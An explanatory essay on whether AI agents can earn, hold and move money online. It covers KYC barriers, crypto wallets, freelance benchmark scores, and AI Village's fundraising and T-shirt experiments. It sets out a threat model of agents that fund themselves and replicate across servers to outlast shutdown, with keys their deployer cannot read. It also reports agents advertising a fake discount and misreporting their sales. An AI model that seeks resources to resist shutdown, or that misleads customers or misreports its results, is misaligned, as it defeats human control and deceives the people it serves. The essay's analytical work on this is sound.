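# Earning, holding and moving capital through purely digital channels

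## What earning, holding and moving money online requires

Earning money through purely digital channels means doing paid work, selling goods or trading assets by computer, and receiving the proceeds in an account or cryptocurrency wallet that is also operated by computer. Freelancers, online shopkeepers and day traders have done this for decades, and AI agents have recently started to. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to pursue a goal over many steps with software tools such as a browser, email or a payment interface. By mid-2026, according to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), such agents routinely held and moved real money in public markets. The money came from people. In one of the two trading systems the paper describes, users funded all 3,505 agents. It is harder to say whether an agent with no body and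 no legal identity could build up capital of its own, and who or what would stop it.

Whether a program can earn and hold money matters to a dispute about whether software without a body can be dangerous. Sceptics point out that a program has no hands, and that whoever runs its server can switch it off. Money would weaken both points, because a program with funds could pay people to do physical work and rent further servers, so switching off the first might not stop it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a platform, RentaHuman, through which agents can already hire people. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) adds that acquiring resources is useful to an agent whatever its final objective, so an agent might seek money without being told to. However, most ways of getting paid online run through a company that can refuse them,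 and if agents can't get around those refusals, lacking a passport or other proof of identity is a serious handicap. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that leading models did fairly well at simplified exercises in obtaining money and computing power, but judged them unlikely to copy themselves across the internet under real conditions.

### Four steps and four refusals

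The agent has to earn money online, receive it, hold it and spend it, and each step involves a different party.

Earning money online depends on a platform, such as a freelance site, a marketplace, a trading venue or a social network, which controls who can open and keep an account. Qu and colleagues attribute many of the risks that working agents face to platforms, which can suspend accounts, limit automated requests and change their policies. A client can also reject the work.

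To receive the payment, the agent needs a payment processor, a company that takes the customer's card payment and passes it on to the seller. Xu (2026) notes in *The Agent Economy* that card networks ask businesses for a legal registration and a tax number. Xu also puts a typical processor's minimum fee at $0.30 plus a percentage, which rules out an agent that sells answers for a tenth of a cent each. *The Agent Economy* argues for blockchain as the remedy.

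A bank or another custodian holds the money, controls it on the owner's behalf, and can carry out, delay or refuse a transfer. Outside agents may be unable to log in to an account even with the customer's permission, since several large US banks moved in October 2026 to block such logins.

Spending requires a willing seller. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* mentions that Amazon has used technical measures to block Meta's assistant Muse, and that Delta and Yelp have also blocked agents. To keep itself running, an agent mainly needs to buy from companies that rent out servers and language models. Some of these companies accept cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter, which provides access to language models, as an example.

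One refusal can be enough to stop an agent, since the money in its wallet is useless if no server company will sell to it. A person can remove most of the refusals at once by letting the agent use their identity. This is the normal arrangement today. Xu observes that every agent has a person behind it who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys. The account holder of record is the person or company whose verified identity is attached to an account and who is legally responsible for it.

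Official plans for agent identity mostly still require that person. Biometric Update's *Estonia’s AI agent ID plan raises new questions about digital identity* reports that Estonia intends to issue "AI ID codes" that let agents act on behalf of people, companies or organisations within set limits. Consumers also seem to want a person involved. Biometric Update's *AI agents may shift where consumers abandon bank onboarding* describes a European survey by the identity company Signicat, in which only 6% would let AI open a savings account from start to finish. An agent can fill in the form, but the customer has to come back to approve the use of their identity and to sign.

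### Accounts and keys

To see how the two kinds of money work, suppose an illustrator in Lisbon draws a logo for a client in Toronto, who owes her $200.

If the client pays by bank transfer, his bank lowers his balance and her bank raises hers. Her bank now has custody of the $200, which is an entry in the bank's records. The bank knows whose entry it is because it asked for her passport before opening the account. This is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, an identity check that a bank, exchange or platform must make, or chooses to make, before serving a customer.

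The client might instead send her 200 units of a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to redeem it at a fixed rate, usually one US dollar. To receive them, she needs only an address, which her laptop can generate in a second without anyone's permission. The address comes with a private key, a secret number that authorises transfers from it. Anyone who has the key can spend the funds, so if a thief copies it, she can lose the $200 and has no bank to call for help.

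But her landlord wants euros, so she sends the stablecoins to an exchange, which sells them and pays the proceeds into her bank account. This service is called an off-ramp (an on-ramp does the reverse), and it will usually ask for her passport. If she had left the coins on the exchange from the start, she would again have been relying on a custodian, because the exchange would have held the keys for her.

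An agent in the illustrator's place would need a passport at the bank and again at the off-ramp, but not for the address. Allen and colleagues define the owner of a bitcoin as the recipient address in a correctly signed message on the Bitcoin blockchain, which doesn't require the owner to be a person. US rules have also applied mainly at the ramps, because 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, treats exchangers and administrators of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not ordinary users. An agent that keeps its own keys and trades only with other key holders might never use a ramp.

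Cryptocurrency only partly frees an agent from companies that can block its money. Qu and colleagues stress that nobody can disable a wallet at the level of the protocol, the shared rules by which the network runs, but the tokens in a wallet can often be frozen. Allen and colleagues point out that payments between agents run overwhelmingly on stablecoins, and that the two big issuers, Circle and Tether, can and do freeze tokens when sanctions authorities ask. An agent can either hold a currency that no issuer can freeze and accept that its price swings, or hold a dollar stablecoin and depend on the company that issues it.

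A wallet does not make an agent independent either. Allen and colleagues list the belief that it does among their field's misconceptions, and they distinguish two kinds of autonomy that it confuses. One is the ability to act on what the system perceives and learns, which modern agents have to a considerable degree. The other is resistance to tampering and shutdown, which a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) has and an agent on a rented server lacks. A wallet adds to neither kind. It lets software pay without a person approving each transfer, which conventional finance can also offer.

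How much control the agent has then depends largely on who else has the key. The person who administers the server can ordinarily read it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents that outlive their owners, describes how an agent could prevent this by generating its key in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor from which nobody, including the person who deployed the agent, can extract it. Reports that an agent "has a wallet" seldom make clear who controls the money, because the word has several meanings. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in agent commerce, deliberately uses it for keys on a blockchain, balances at a custodian and borrowed payment credentials. With the last two, an institution can still refuse a transaction.

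### The self-sovereign agent

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley described what software would need to operate without any human backer. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. Such an agent has to work without real-time oversight, cover its own costs, survive the loss of any one host, and adapt when conditions change. They divide the progress toward such an agent into four levels.

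- **Level 1, tool-assisted.** The agent browses, writes code and calls services, while a sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing power and the means of payment. The sponsor can end it by stopping the process or revoking its credentials.
- **Level 2, economically self-sustained.** The agent holds and spends funds, and its expected revenue covers its costs. It still runs on a particular host or through an account tied to someone's identity, so shutting that down disables it whatever its balance.
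- **Level 3, replication-persistent.** The agent buys new servers, copies its keys, policies and memory to them, and carries on there. This works when λ_spawn > λ_takedown, that is, when new copies start faster than others can remove them. If hosting companies delete two copies a week, the agent has to bring up more than two.
- **Level 4, fully self-sovereign.** The agent also rewrites its own strategies and code, tests the changes and undoes the bad ones. Its developer could launch it and walk away.

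Level 3 is mostly a matter of spending, and an agent can't spend for long what it hasn't earned. So the scheme rests on the threshold for level 2, which Qu and colleagues write as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's total revenue over some period, such as a day or a week, and E[R] is its expected value, the average over good and bad periods weighted by how likely each is. The other terms are costs over the same period, which together make up the running cost. C_inf is the cost of calls to the language model (inference), C_tool the cost of outside tools and paid data services, C_cloud the rent for servers and storage, C_tx the fees on cryptocurrency transactions, and C_retry the money wasted on failed attempts. An agent that meets the condition is self-funding, meaning nobody has to keep paying for it.

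This example of a day's budget uses invented numbers. The agent cleans up spreadsheets for $10 a job. It takes on five jobs a day, and clients accept and pay for three of them on average.

| Item | Dollars per day |
|---|---|
| Expected revenue, E[R] | 30 |
| Model calls, C_inf | 12 |
| Paid tools, C_tool | 4 |
| Server and storage, C_cloud | 3 |
| Transaction fees, C_tx | 1 |
| Failed attempts, C_retry | 6 |
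| Running cost | 26 |
| Surplus | 4 |

The agent narrowly covers its own costs. If clients accepted two and a half jobs a day instead of three, revenue would fall to $25 and the agent would lose $1.

The formula is a sensible start, but it omits the cost of goods and unpaid human help. Leaving out the cost of goods suits a seller of labour but not a shop. The more general measure, net earnings, is revenue minus both the cost of goods and services sold and the running cost. If the person who lent the spreadsheet agent an account spends fifteen minutes a day answering security emails, that is $5 of unpaid labour at $20 an hour, which is more than the whole surplus.

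An agent also needs seed capital, because it can meet the condition on average and still run out of money during a bad run. If it only breaks even on average and its results vary, such a run will eventually empty any finite wallet. A steady surplus lowers the risk, as does a larger reserve, which Qu and colleagues accept that an agent would need. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes bankruptcy as less serious, on the grounds that a bankrupt agent is not dead and anyone with a little money to spare can revive it, but an agent that relies on such a rescue depends on a sponsor again.

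Two trading agents with identical skill could end the year on opposite sides of break-even because one has more capital. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, estimates the yearly cost of model calls as D × N × C_req, where D is the number of trading days, N the number of decisions per day and C_req the cost of one request. With invented values of 250 days, 20 decisions and 5 cents, the cost is $250. *The Price of Thought* (2026) expresses this kind of cost in basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the portfolio, as 10,000 × C/A, where C is the inference cost and A the capital. For an agent with $1,000, $250 is 2,500 basis points, so it must gain 25% a year to cover its model calls. With $100,000, it needs to gain only 0.25%.

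### How near such agents are

Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents "not a distant hypothetical but a near-term possibility". They argue that wallets, agents that earn something, methods for automatic updating, and server companies that take cryptocurrency all exist, so someone could put them together.

The evidence on earning is the thinnest. Besides research on freelance work and trading, the paper cites a LinkedIn post whose writer describes an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or about 10 cents a post. It also cites a reported running cost of about one dollar an hour for one cheap model, MiniMax M2.5. If the blogging agent had run around the clock at that rate, the week would have cost $168 and left $32 for everything else. The two figures come from different systems, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale, and one week's earnings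 are weak evidence of the next week's. The paper describes payments arriving directly in a wallet that the agent controls. It does not address the fact that platforms like those in its examples, a freelance site and one that pays for blog posts, pay registered users.

The paper reports little evidence so far that agents can support themselves over long periods in realistic settings, and cites a success rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, a test built on freelance projects. Small early mistakes accumulate over a long job, and agents that modify themselves often break what used to work. According to the paper, there was no known comprehensive benchmark at the time that measured revenue and running cost together.

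That last gap has since narrowed. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) puts a price on each action, so an agent has to choose which evidence is worth buying. *CoffeeBench* (2026) has models run a coffee roaster for 90 simulated days in an economy of other agents, and reports the cost of model calls beside net income. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made about $15,900 on $42 of calls, GPT-6 Astra about $14,400 on $116, and Claude Opus 5.5 about $5,600 on $156. I would not conclude from these margins that running cost hardly matters in real business, because the simulation supplies the business and the trading partners, and the agent never has to pass a bank's compliance checks.

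Agents look worse in *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that buy data with a wallet and counts a failed payment task at its full cost. When a seller demanded a second payment for data that the agent had already bought, agents paid again in 52 of 108 encounters. Blockchain payments cannot be reversed once they settle, so the retry term in the formula may have to cover money lost to dishonest sellers as well as wasted model calls. An agent known to pay twice would presumably attract more dishonest sellers.

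Critics of the idea say that an agent without a sponsor will cost more to run than it can earn. Qu and colleagues concede this for the near term and use it to explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, which is slightly at odds with their headline claim. They reply that an agent needs only one narrow profitable trade, or intermittent periods of profit, and that models keep getting cheaper.

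I find this argument persuasive that self-funding is possible, but less persuasive that it would last. If one agent can do a trade cheaply, other people's agents can too, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost. The paper itself predicts that profit opportunities will decay. Cheaper models help all competitors equally. An agent that earns only now and then has to live on reserves in between, which again raises the question of who supplied them. Cheaper inference also doesn't get an agent past an identity check. Allen and colleagues cite experiments in which models completed many of the separate tasks involved in copying themselves to outside servers but not the whole sequence, and identity verification was a particular obstacle.

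A claim that some agent has made money is therefore hard to judge until one knows five things about it.

1. **Where did the seed capital come from?** A grant, a loan, a developer's own pocket and a crowd of users are all human sources, and a gain on a large gift is different from a start at zero.
2. **Who was the account holder of record, or who had the private key?** Qu and colleagues themselves expect that developers will at first prefer wallets that they share with their agents, or that pass them part of the surplus, because that is how developers profit.
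3. **What were the net earnings?** Revenue alone can hide the cost of stock, model calls and failed attempts.
4. **What did people have to do?** This includes passing identity checks, signing contracts, fixing mistakes, and buying from the agent because it was an agent.
5. **What stopped it?** It may have been a platform, a payment processor, a bank or a seller. It may also have been a bad product, an empty wallet, or the person who owned the server.

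## Freelance work: the Remote Labor Index

Freelancing is probably the easiest online business for an agent to enter, since it needs no stock and little seed capital. A client on a platform such as Upwork posts a brief, a freelancer sends back files, and the platform passes on the client's payment minus a commission. The best evidence on whether agents can do the work comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test released in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. At that time the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that the top score had reached 41.3% by 10 November 2026. These scores don't measure income, because the agents in the test did not have to win clients and received no payment from them.

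### Real projects with real prices

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 projects that human professionals had already completed. They recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each, and discarded whatever was incomplete or unsuitable. They added some work from elsewhere with its makers' permission. Each project consists of the brief, the input files, and the finished work, which serves as the standard of comparison.

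The projects fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including animation, 3D modelling, architecture, audio production, game development, data analysis and contract law. One project is to produce three bathroom designs and six furniture layouts for a flat, starting from a scanned floor plan and site photographs. Another is to build a browser game in which players merge falling objects, with music, sound effects and a total file size under 5 MB.

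The median project cost $200 and took a person 11.5 hours. A few large commissions pull the averages up to $633 and 28.9 hours, and the most expensive project cost $22,500. The projects total more than 6,000 hours of work and $143,991. The freelancers reported the prices and hours themselves, and some prices are their estimates of a fair fee, so the dollar total is only roughly what clients paid.

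Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client, joining a team or testing a client's live systems, as well as work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. These exclusions remove some of the hardest parts of freelancing. But the researchers also dropped content writing and related categories because they judged that AI could already do many of those projects, which lowers the scores. The share of all freelance work that agents can do could therefore be higher or lower than the 41.3% score.

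OpenAI's *SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tried something similar for software alone. It attached real freelance prices to programming jobs and tested whether language models could earn $1 million from them. Mazeika and colleagues group it with tests of specialised skills, and argue that freelance work is much less concentrated in software than such tests suggest. However, their comparison counts Upwork's categories rather than individual jobs, and they acknowledge that the jobs lean more towards software.

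### What a reasonable client would accept

The agent received the brief and the input files and was told not to ask questions. For each project, three human evaluators then compared its files with the professional's. They judged whether the agent's work satisfied the brief at least as well as the professional's, so that a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decided. The evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average and agreed with one another 94.4% of the time.

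Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every success because, with scores this low, a few mistaken passes would have badly distorted the result. They also re-evaluated a sample from 50 projects and found no wrongly rejected work. Their "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass. In estimating income, it can stand in for an acceptance rate, the share of jobs for which a client would pay.

The index is an imperfect stand-in for real freelance work. Real clients have no professional version to compare with, which may make them more lenient, and they can ask for revisions, which the agents had no chance to make. But a builder working from a floor plan may discover errors that an evaluator misses in eleven minutes. The researchers also edited each brief to include everything the agent needed, whereas freelancers often have to find out what the client wants. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks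 tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness. But they consider its tasks too well-defined and self-contained for a high score to show that AI can take over a whole profession.

### The rise to 41.3%

The following table shows the best published scores at three dates, with the runners-up for the most recent one.

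| Date | Agent or model | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |

Some reports give the July score as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had covered only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to Fable 5. The later figure of 15.8% comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

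Some of the rise since launch is due to more generous conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports an initial limit of $30 per project, with agents spending $2.34 on average. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety raised the limit to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, whose model calls cost more. It gave each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with over 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor where necessary. It also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, until it accepted the work or the money ran out.

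However, better conditions can't explain most of the increase. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also had the new set-up in July but reached only 6.3% and 8.3%. The gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in November is larger than the rise from launch to July.

The Center for AI Safety says that the score doubles every three months, and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The figures are consistent with four doublings in a little over a year, but as Welingelichte Kringen points out, a percentage can't keep doubling. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models that attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two results are compatible, because meeting an employer's standard is different from producing one set of files that a client will accept.

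### Why work fails

Mazeika and colleagues categorized the reasons evaluators wrote in roughly 400 evaluations at launch. Poor quality affected 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing or unfinished parts 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files 14.8%. A submission could have several faults. Examples include a video that lasted 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes, and a house whose appearance changed from one 3D view to the next.

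Faults in more recent work are harder to spot. In July the Center for AI Safety showed three projects from Fable 5 that looked much better than earlier attempts, but judged that none would pass as finished work. The prongs on its engagement ring, for example, were crudely rounded. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A client might pay after seeing the picture, then demand a refund after opening the model.

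By November the best results were in sound editing, logos and advertisements, reports, and finding and organising data. Jobs with many files that have to match, such as building drawings, were still the hardest, and programming jobs often went wrong too.

An agent could protect its reputation by submitting only its good work, but it would first have to recognise it. The Center for AI Safety observed that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. It also built an automated judge, tuned it on older models, and tested it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. If GPT-5.5 had sent clients only the work this judge approved, about two in three clients would still have had reason to reject it.

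### Expected income per job

Whether an agent could live on such work depends on what it earns from an average attempt:

expected income per job = acceptance rate × price − running cost per attempt

The agent pays the running cost of every job, including those the client rejects. For a self-funding agent to break even on a single job, the expected payment, allowing for the chance of rejection, must cover that cost.

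At the launch acceptance rate of 2.5%, an agent would earn an average of $5 per attempt at a $200 job, leaving $2.66 after $2.34 in running costs. On paper, the agent would make a profit even though it fails 39 times out of 40, because each failure costs so little.

The cost of achieving the newest rate is harder to estimate, because a better agent also costs more to run. The next table uses the July limits of $50 and $150 in place of the running cost of an agent with a 41.3% rate. These figures are probably too high, because the Center for AI Safety set the limits so that most projects would finish for less.

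| Acceptance rate | Running cost per attempt | Income per $200 job | Income per $633 job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $2.34 | $2.66 | $13.49 |
| 41.3% | $50 | $32.60 | $211.43 |
| 41.3% | $150 | −$67.40 | $111.43 |

On a $200 job, the better agent breaks even at a running cost of $82.60. Above that, it loses money and does worse than the far less capable agent of 2025. Its operator would have to decide how much to spend on each attempt, because a higher budget raises the acceptance rate.

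The $633 column assumes that an agent succeeds as often on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. This was not true at launch, when Mazeika and colleagues credited Manus with 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the money ($1,720 of a possible $143,991). Its six or so successes were worth about $287 each. Newer models may do better on expensive jobs, because in July the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall on projects that took humans longer, and those generally cost more.

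Refunds and bad reviews can considerably reduce the income per job. The $200 job, with a 41.3% acceptance rate and a running cost of $50, brings in $32.60. If one in ten clients who accept the work later gets a refund, the effective acceptance rate falls to 37.2% and the income to $24.34. If bad reviews also force the agent to lower its price to $150, the income falls to $5.76. A 10% platform commission would then leave 18 cents, which is less than one minute of a person's time is worth. The refund rate, the lower price and the commission are invented.

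Bad reviews also reduce the number of jobs an agent gets, and they do the most harm at the start. If each job has an independent 41.3% chance of success, about one new agent in five fails its first three jobs. If the chance is 2.5%, about 93 in 100 do. The 2025 agent's paper profit depends on an unlimited supply of clients who don't read reviews.

The agent's best chance would be to take only the jobs it does well. Suppose it sells logos at $50, clients accept four in five, and each attempt costs it $5. It earns an average of $35 per job, slightly more than the general-purpose agent in the second row of the table earns on a $200 job, and disappoints far fewer clients. This supports Qu and colleagues' argument that an agent needs only one narrow profitable trade. It is less certain that clients will keep paying $50 for a logo that a chatbot can make.

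### Winning clients and getting paid

Manus did not receive the $1,720. The researchers paid for the freelancers' samples and the agents' running costs. The freelancers had verified Upwork accounts and had, on average, completed 89 jobs and earned $23,364 there. An agent that opens its own account starts without verification or a work history.

Upwork and Fiverr, another large platform, can ask sellers for a government-issued identity document. They pay out to bank accounts or through payment services such as PayPal and Payoneer, which run their own KYC checks. Upwork's terms have also long prohibited shared accounts and unauthorised automated access, so an agent could lose its account even if a person had passed the identity check for it. A refusal at payout would cost the agent more than one at registration, because it would already have done the work and paid its running costs, while the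 platform would still hold the client's money.

A person could lend the agent an account, much as North Korea's remote workers use borrowed identities. The account would be in the lender's name, so the agent would get money only if the lender passed it on. A marketplace that registered agents as sellers and paid them in stablecoins would remove the need for a lender, but the agent would still have to attract clients there.

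Freelancers also sell AI's work under their own names. About 76% of those on Fiverr use AI tools, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). The article also describes a marketing consultant who used AI to serve twice as many clients and raised their hourly rate by 20%. The freelancer finds the client, answers questions, is responsible for the result and keeps whatever is left after paying for the model, so the agent accumulates nothing.

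An agent working alone would also be entering a shrinking part of the market. Upwork told investors that AI was reducing business in contracts of $500 or less in the first quarter of 2026, a range that includes more than half of the index's projects. Huxiu also cites the data company Vollna, which examined over 2.2 million Upwork listings from 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 main categories. Writing fell 32% and translation fell 20%. Entry-level projects, where a seller without a record would normally start, fell a further 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

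Some demand has moved to projects that involve AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that these have larger budgets and more hours of work. Both companies have an interest in that conclusion, though it may well be right. The shift may not help an unknown seller, because Huxiu reports that nearly half of the AI-related IT projects require expert-level experience. In generative AI and creative production, the number of contracts on Upwork rose by 90% in a year, but average income per contract fell by 13%.

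SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarises a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, a freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would be hired in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. The posted hourly rate became more useful, and demand shifted towards cheaper sellers. An agent with no track record could therefore compete on price a little more easily than before, though a good record keeps most of its value.

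At a 41.3% acceptance rate and $50 per attempt, the break-even price is about $121, before refunds and commission. A human freelancer who uses the same AI model can avoid some failed attempts by asking the client a question or noticing that the 3D model doesn't match the picture.

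## Fundraising and T-shirt sales by the agents of AI Village

In AI Village, a public experiment that began in April 2025, finding people willing to pay was most of the agents' job. The Remote Labor Index, by contrast, gave its agents their projects. The AI Village agents raised $1,984 for charity in spring 2025, made $255 that summer competing to sell T-shirts, and raised only $510 for charity in April 2026, although the models were much more capable than a year earlier.

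AI Digest, part of the American charity Sage, publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI for the public and runs the Village. Its director, Adam Binksmith, explains in *How the AI Village works* that each agent has its own Linux computer with internet access, a Google account and a place in a shared group chat. The model behind the agent repeatedly receives a screenshot and chooses an action, such as a click or a chat message. Since a model can take in only so much text at once, the agent regularly writes notes and starts afresh from them. The public can watch the agents live. In the first months, viewers could also write in the chat, where some helped the agents past obstacles and others sent them on pointless errands.

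### The 2025 fundraiser

AI Digest began with four agents and told them to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as they could. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. According to AI Village's *Season 1 Recap*, they worked about two hours a day for 30 days and raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. In AI Digest's Village timeline, the fundraiser lasts 38 days from start to finish. The agents picked Helen Keller International for its vitamin A programme and added the Malaria Consortium for European donors who could not give to an American charity.

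Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up a JustGiving fundraising page and a Twitter account, answered questions from the public, sent a press release, and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers are particularly interested in such charities. Its most successful tweets were about a company of mosquitoes whose executives panic over donations to malaria prevention. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky credits this agent with most of the total raised.

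The other agents mostly got stuck. Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot while o1 was still collecting the reputation points it needed to post. Several agents typed an email's subject into the address field. GPT-4o kept pausing itself. AI Digest replaced GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the end.

Binksmith reported in *Introducing the AI Village* that the agents had raised $300 after the first week and that people in the chat regularly gave them input. A viewer suggested the picture for the Twitter profile, and someone pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made up the email address it was sending a thank-you note to. Other visitors asked for a game of Wordle, an itinerary for Warsaw or maths exercises in Spanish, and the agents obliged. AI Digest's staff urged the agents to stop writing planning documents and do something else. According to Tekofsky (2026) in *More capable AI, less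 money raised*, viewers were also the main source of the donations.

The agents never held this money. Fundraising sites passed it to the charities, so no agent needed a bank account or a KYC check. That made fundraising easier than running a business, but left the agents with nothing to spend afterwards.

### The T-shirt contest

In late June 2025, AI Digest told four agents to each open a merchandise shop, and said the one that made the most profit would win. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, now competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest lasted 20 days.

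All four ended up on Printful, a print-on-demand service. The seller uploads a design, chooses the products to put it on and sets a price. Printful makes each product only after a customer orders it, then posts it to the customer. If a customer pays $20 for a shirt with a base cost of $14 (invented figures), the seller keeps $6. The seller needs no stock and hardly any seed capital, which suited these agents because they had no budget, even for advertising. Agents in other experiments, Project Vend and the businesses of Andon Labs, have had a company card and hired staff.

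But the agents did need a person's identity. Gemini 2.5 Pro recounts in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* that the agents received Binksmith's details for the steps that required human verification. AI Digest's staff corrected several other claims in the post but not this one. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, the two Claude models asked viewers to solve the CAPTCHAs they encountered, which are puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. The contest therefore gives no evidence that an agent could have opened a shop alone.

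At the end Binksmith checked the Printful accounts and announced the results, which appear in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025).

| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 |
| Total | 44 | $979 | $255 |

Gemini's four orders contradict AI Digest's own timeline, according to which Gemini never managed to list a product. A language model wrote that summary, and the site warns that it may contain mistakes. According to the staff's notes on Gemini's post, its shop went online 13 days before the contest ended and its T-shirt 5 days before. Gemini did lose most of the contest to technical trouble, nearly all of which it caused itself. It kept clicking in the wrong place, blamed the software, and recorded each failure in its notes as a bug, which Tekofsky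 thinks led it to expect more bugs. It emailed the help desk and ignored the reply. Eventually it published an appeal titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI", and a staff member worked out what was wrong and restarted its computer. After the contest, an onlooker explained another of its supposed bugs. The "Continue" button hadn't worked because Gemini was trying to price shirts below Printful's base cost.

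Claude Opus 4 won by writing more than anyone else. It posted over 25 articles on Telegraph, a site that publishes without checking even an email address. It also advertised a 38.5% "mystery discount" that did not exist. Its rival o3 went through the checkout and published a correction.

The marketing may not have mattered much. Claude Opus 4 reported 40 orders when it had 24, o3 reported none when it had eight, and Gemini was surprised to learn that it had sold anything. The o3 and Gemini shops made money while the agents running them believed they had sold nothing. Agents that misread their own sales can't have learned from them which designs or advertisements worked.

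The most likely explanation is that the customers were already watching the agents. Tekofsky says that viewers often served as the agents' audience and customers. Early in the contest, viewers had also made up a boom in squirrel and bear merchandise, and Gemini designed a bear shirt in response, after which AI Digest closed the chat to humans. Most of the T-shirts came in a single size because the agents had not noticed that Printful required a click for each size. One viewer bought an extra-small shirt they could not wear because the shop offered no other size. A stranger looking for a T-shirt would have gone elsewhere, so this buyer presumably wanted a souvenir or wanted the agent to make a sale.

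### Better models, less money

On 2 April 2026, the Village's first anniversary, AI Digest set the fundraising goal again, for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It kept the number of models at four to make the two years easier to compare, though two more joined in the last days. The agents chose Doctors Without Borders as their charity and aimed to raise $5,000.

The agents of 2026 produced far more fundraising material than those of 2025 had. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) lists a 29-page website, two videos, a quiz, a memory game about medical supplies, and a poem that would appear once donations reached $500. Gemini 3.1 Pro, posting as gemini-3-1-pro on a site for programmers, offered code reviews and scripts in exchange for donations (*New YouTube Video*, 2026). This was the closest either fundraiser came to selling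 work.

The final total in Tekofsky's account is $510 from 17 donors, an average of $30 each. The donation page that AI Village (2026) set up shows $505 and notes from donors congratulating the agents on their anniversary and calling them "trailblazers" and "precious". One gift came jointly from another copy of Claude Opus 4.6 and its "principal", a man called Evan, who presumably paid.

Tekofsky's main explanation is that people were less excited to follow along. AI Digest had closed the chat to humans by then, so viewers could no longer talk to the agents, nudge them or help them. Many people were also using agents at work, so a fundraiser run by AI was no longer much of a novelty.

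The agents also spent most of their effort promoting the fundraiser to other AIs, which had no money. They had spent the previous week talking to agents outside the Village. Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents with 37 writers, and wrote 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments. On Twitter, GPT-5.4 barely reached ten followers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds in 2025.

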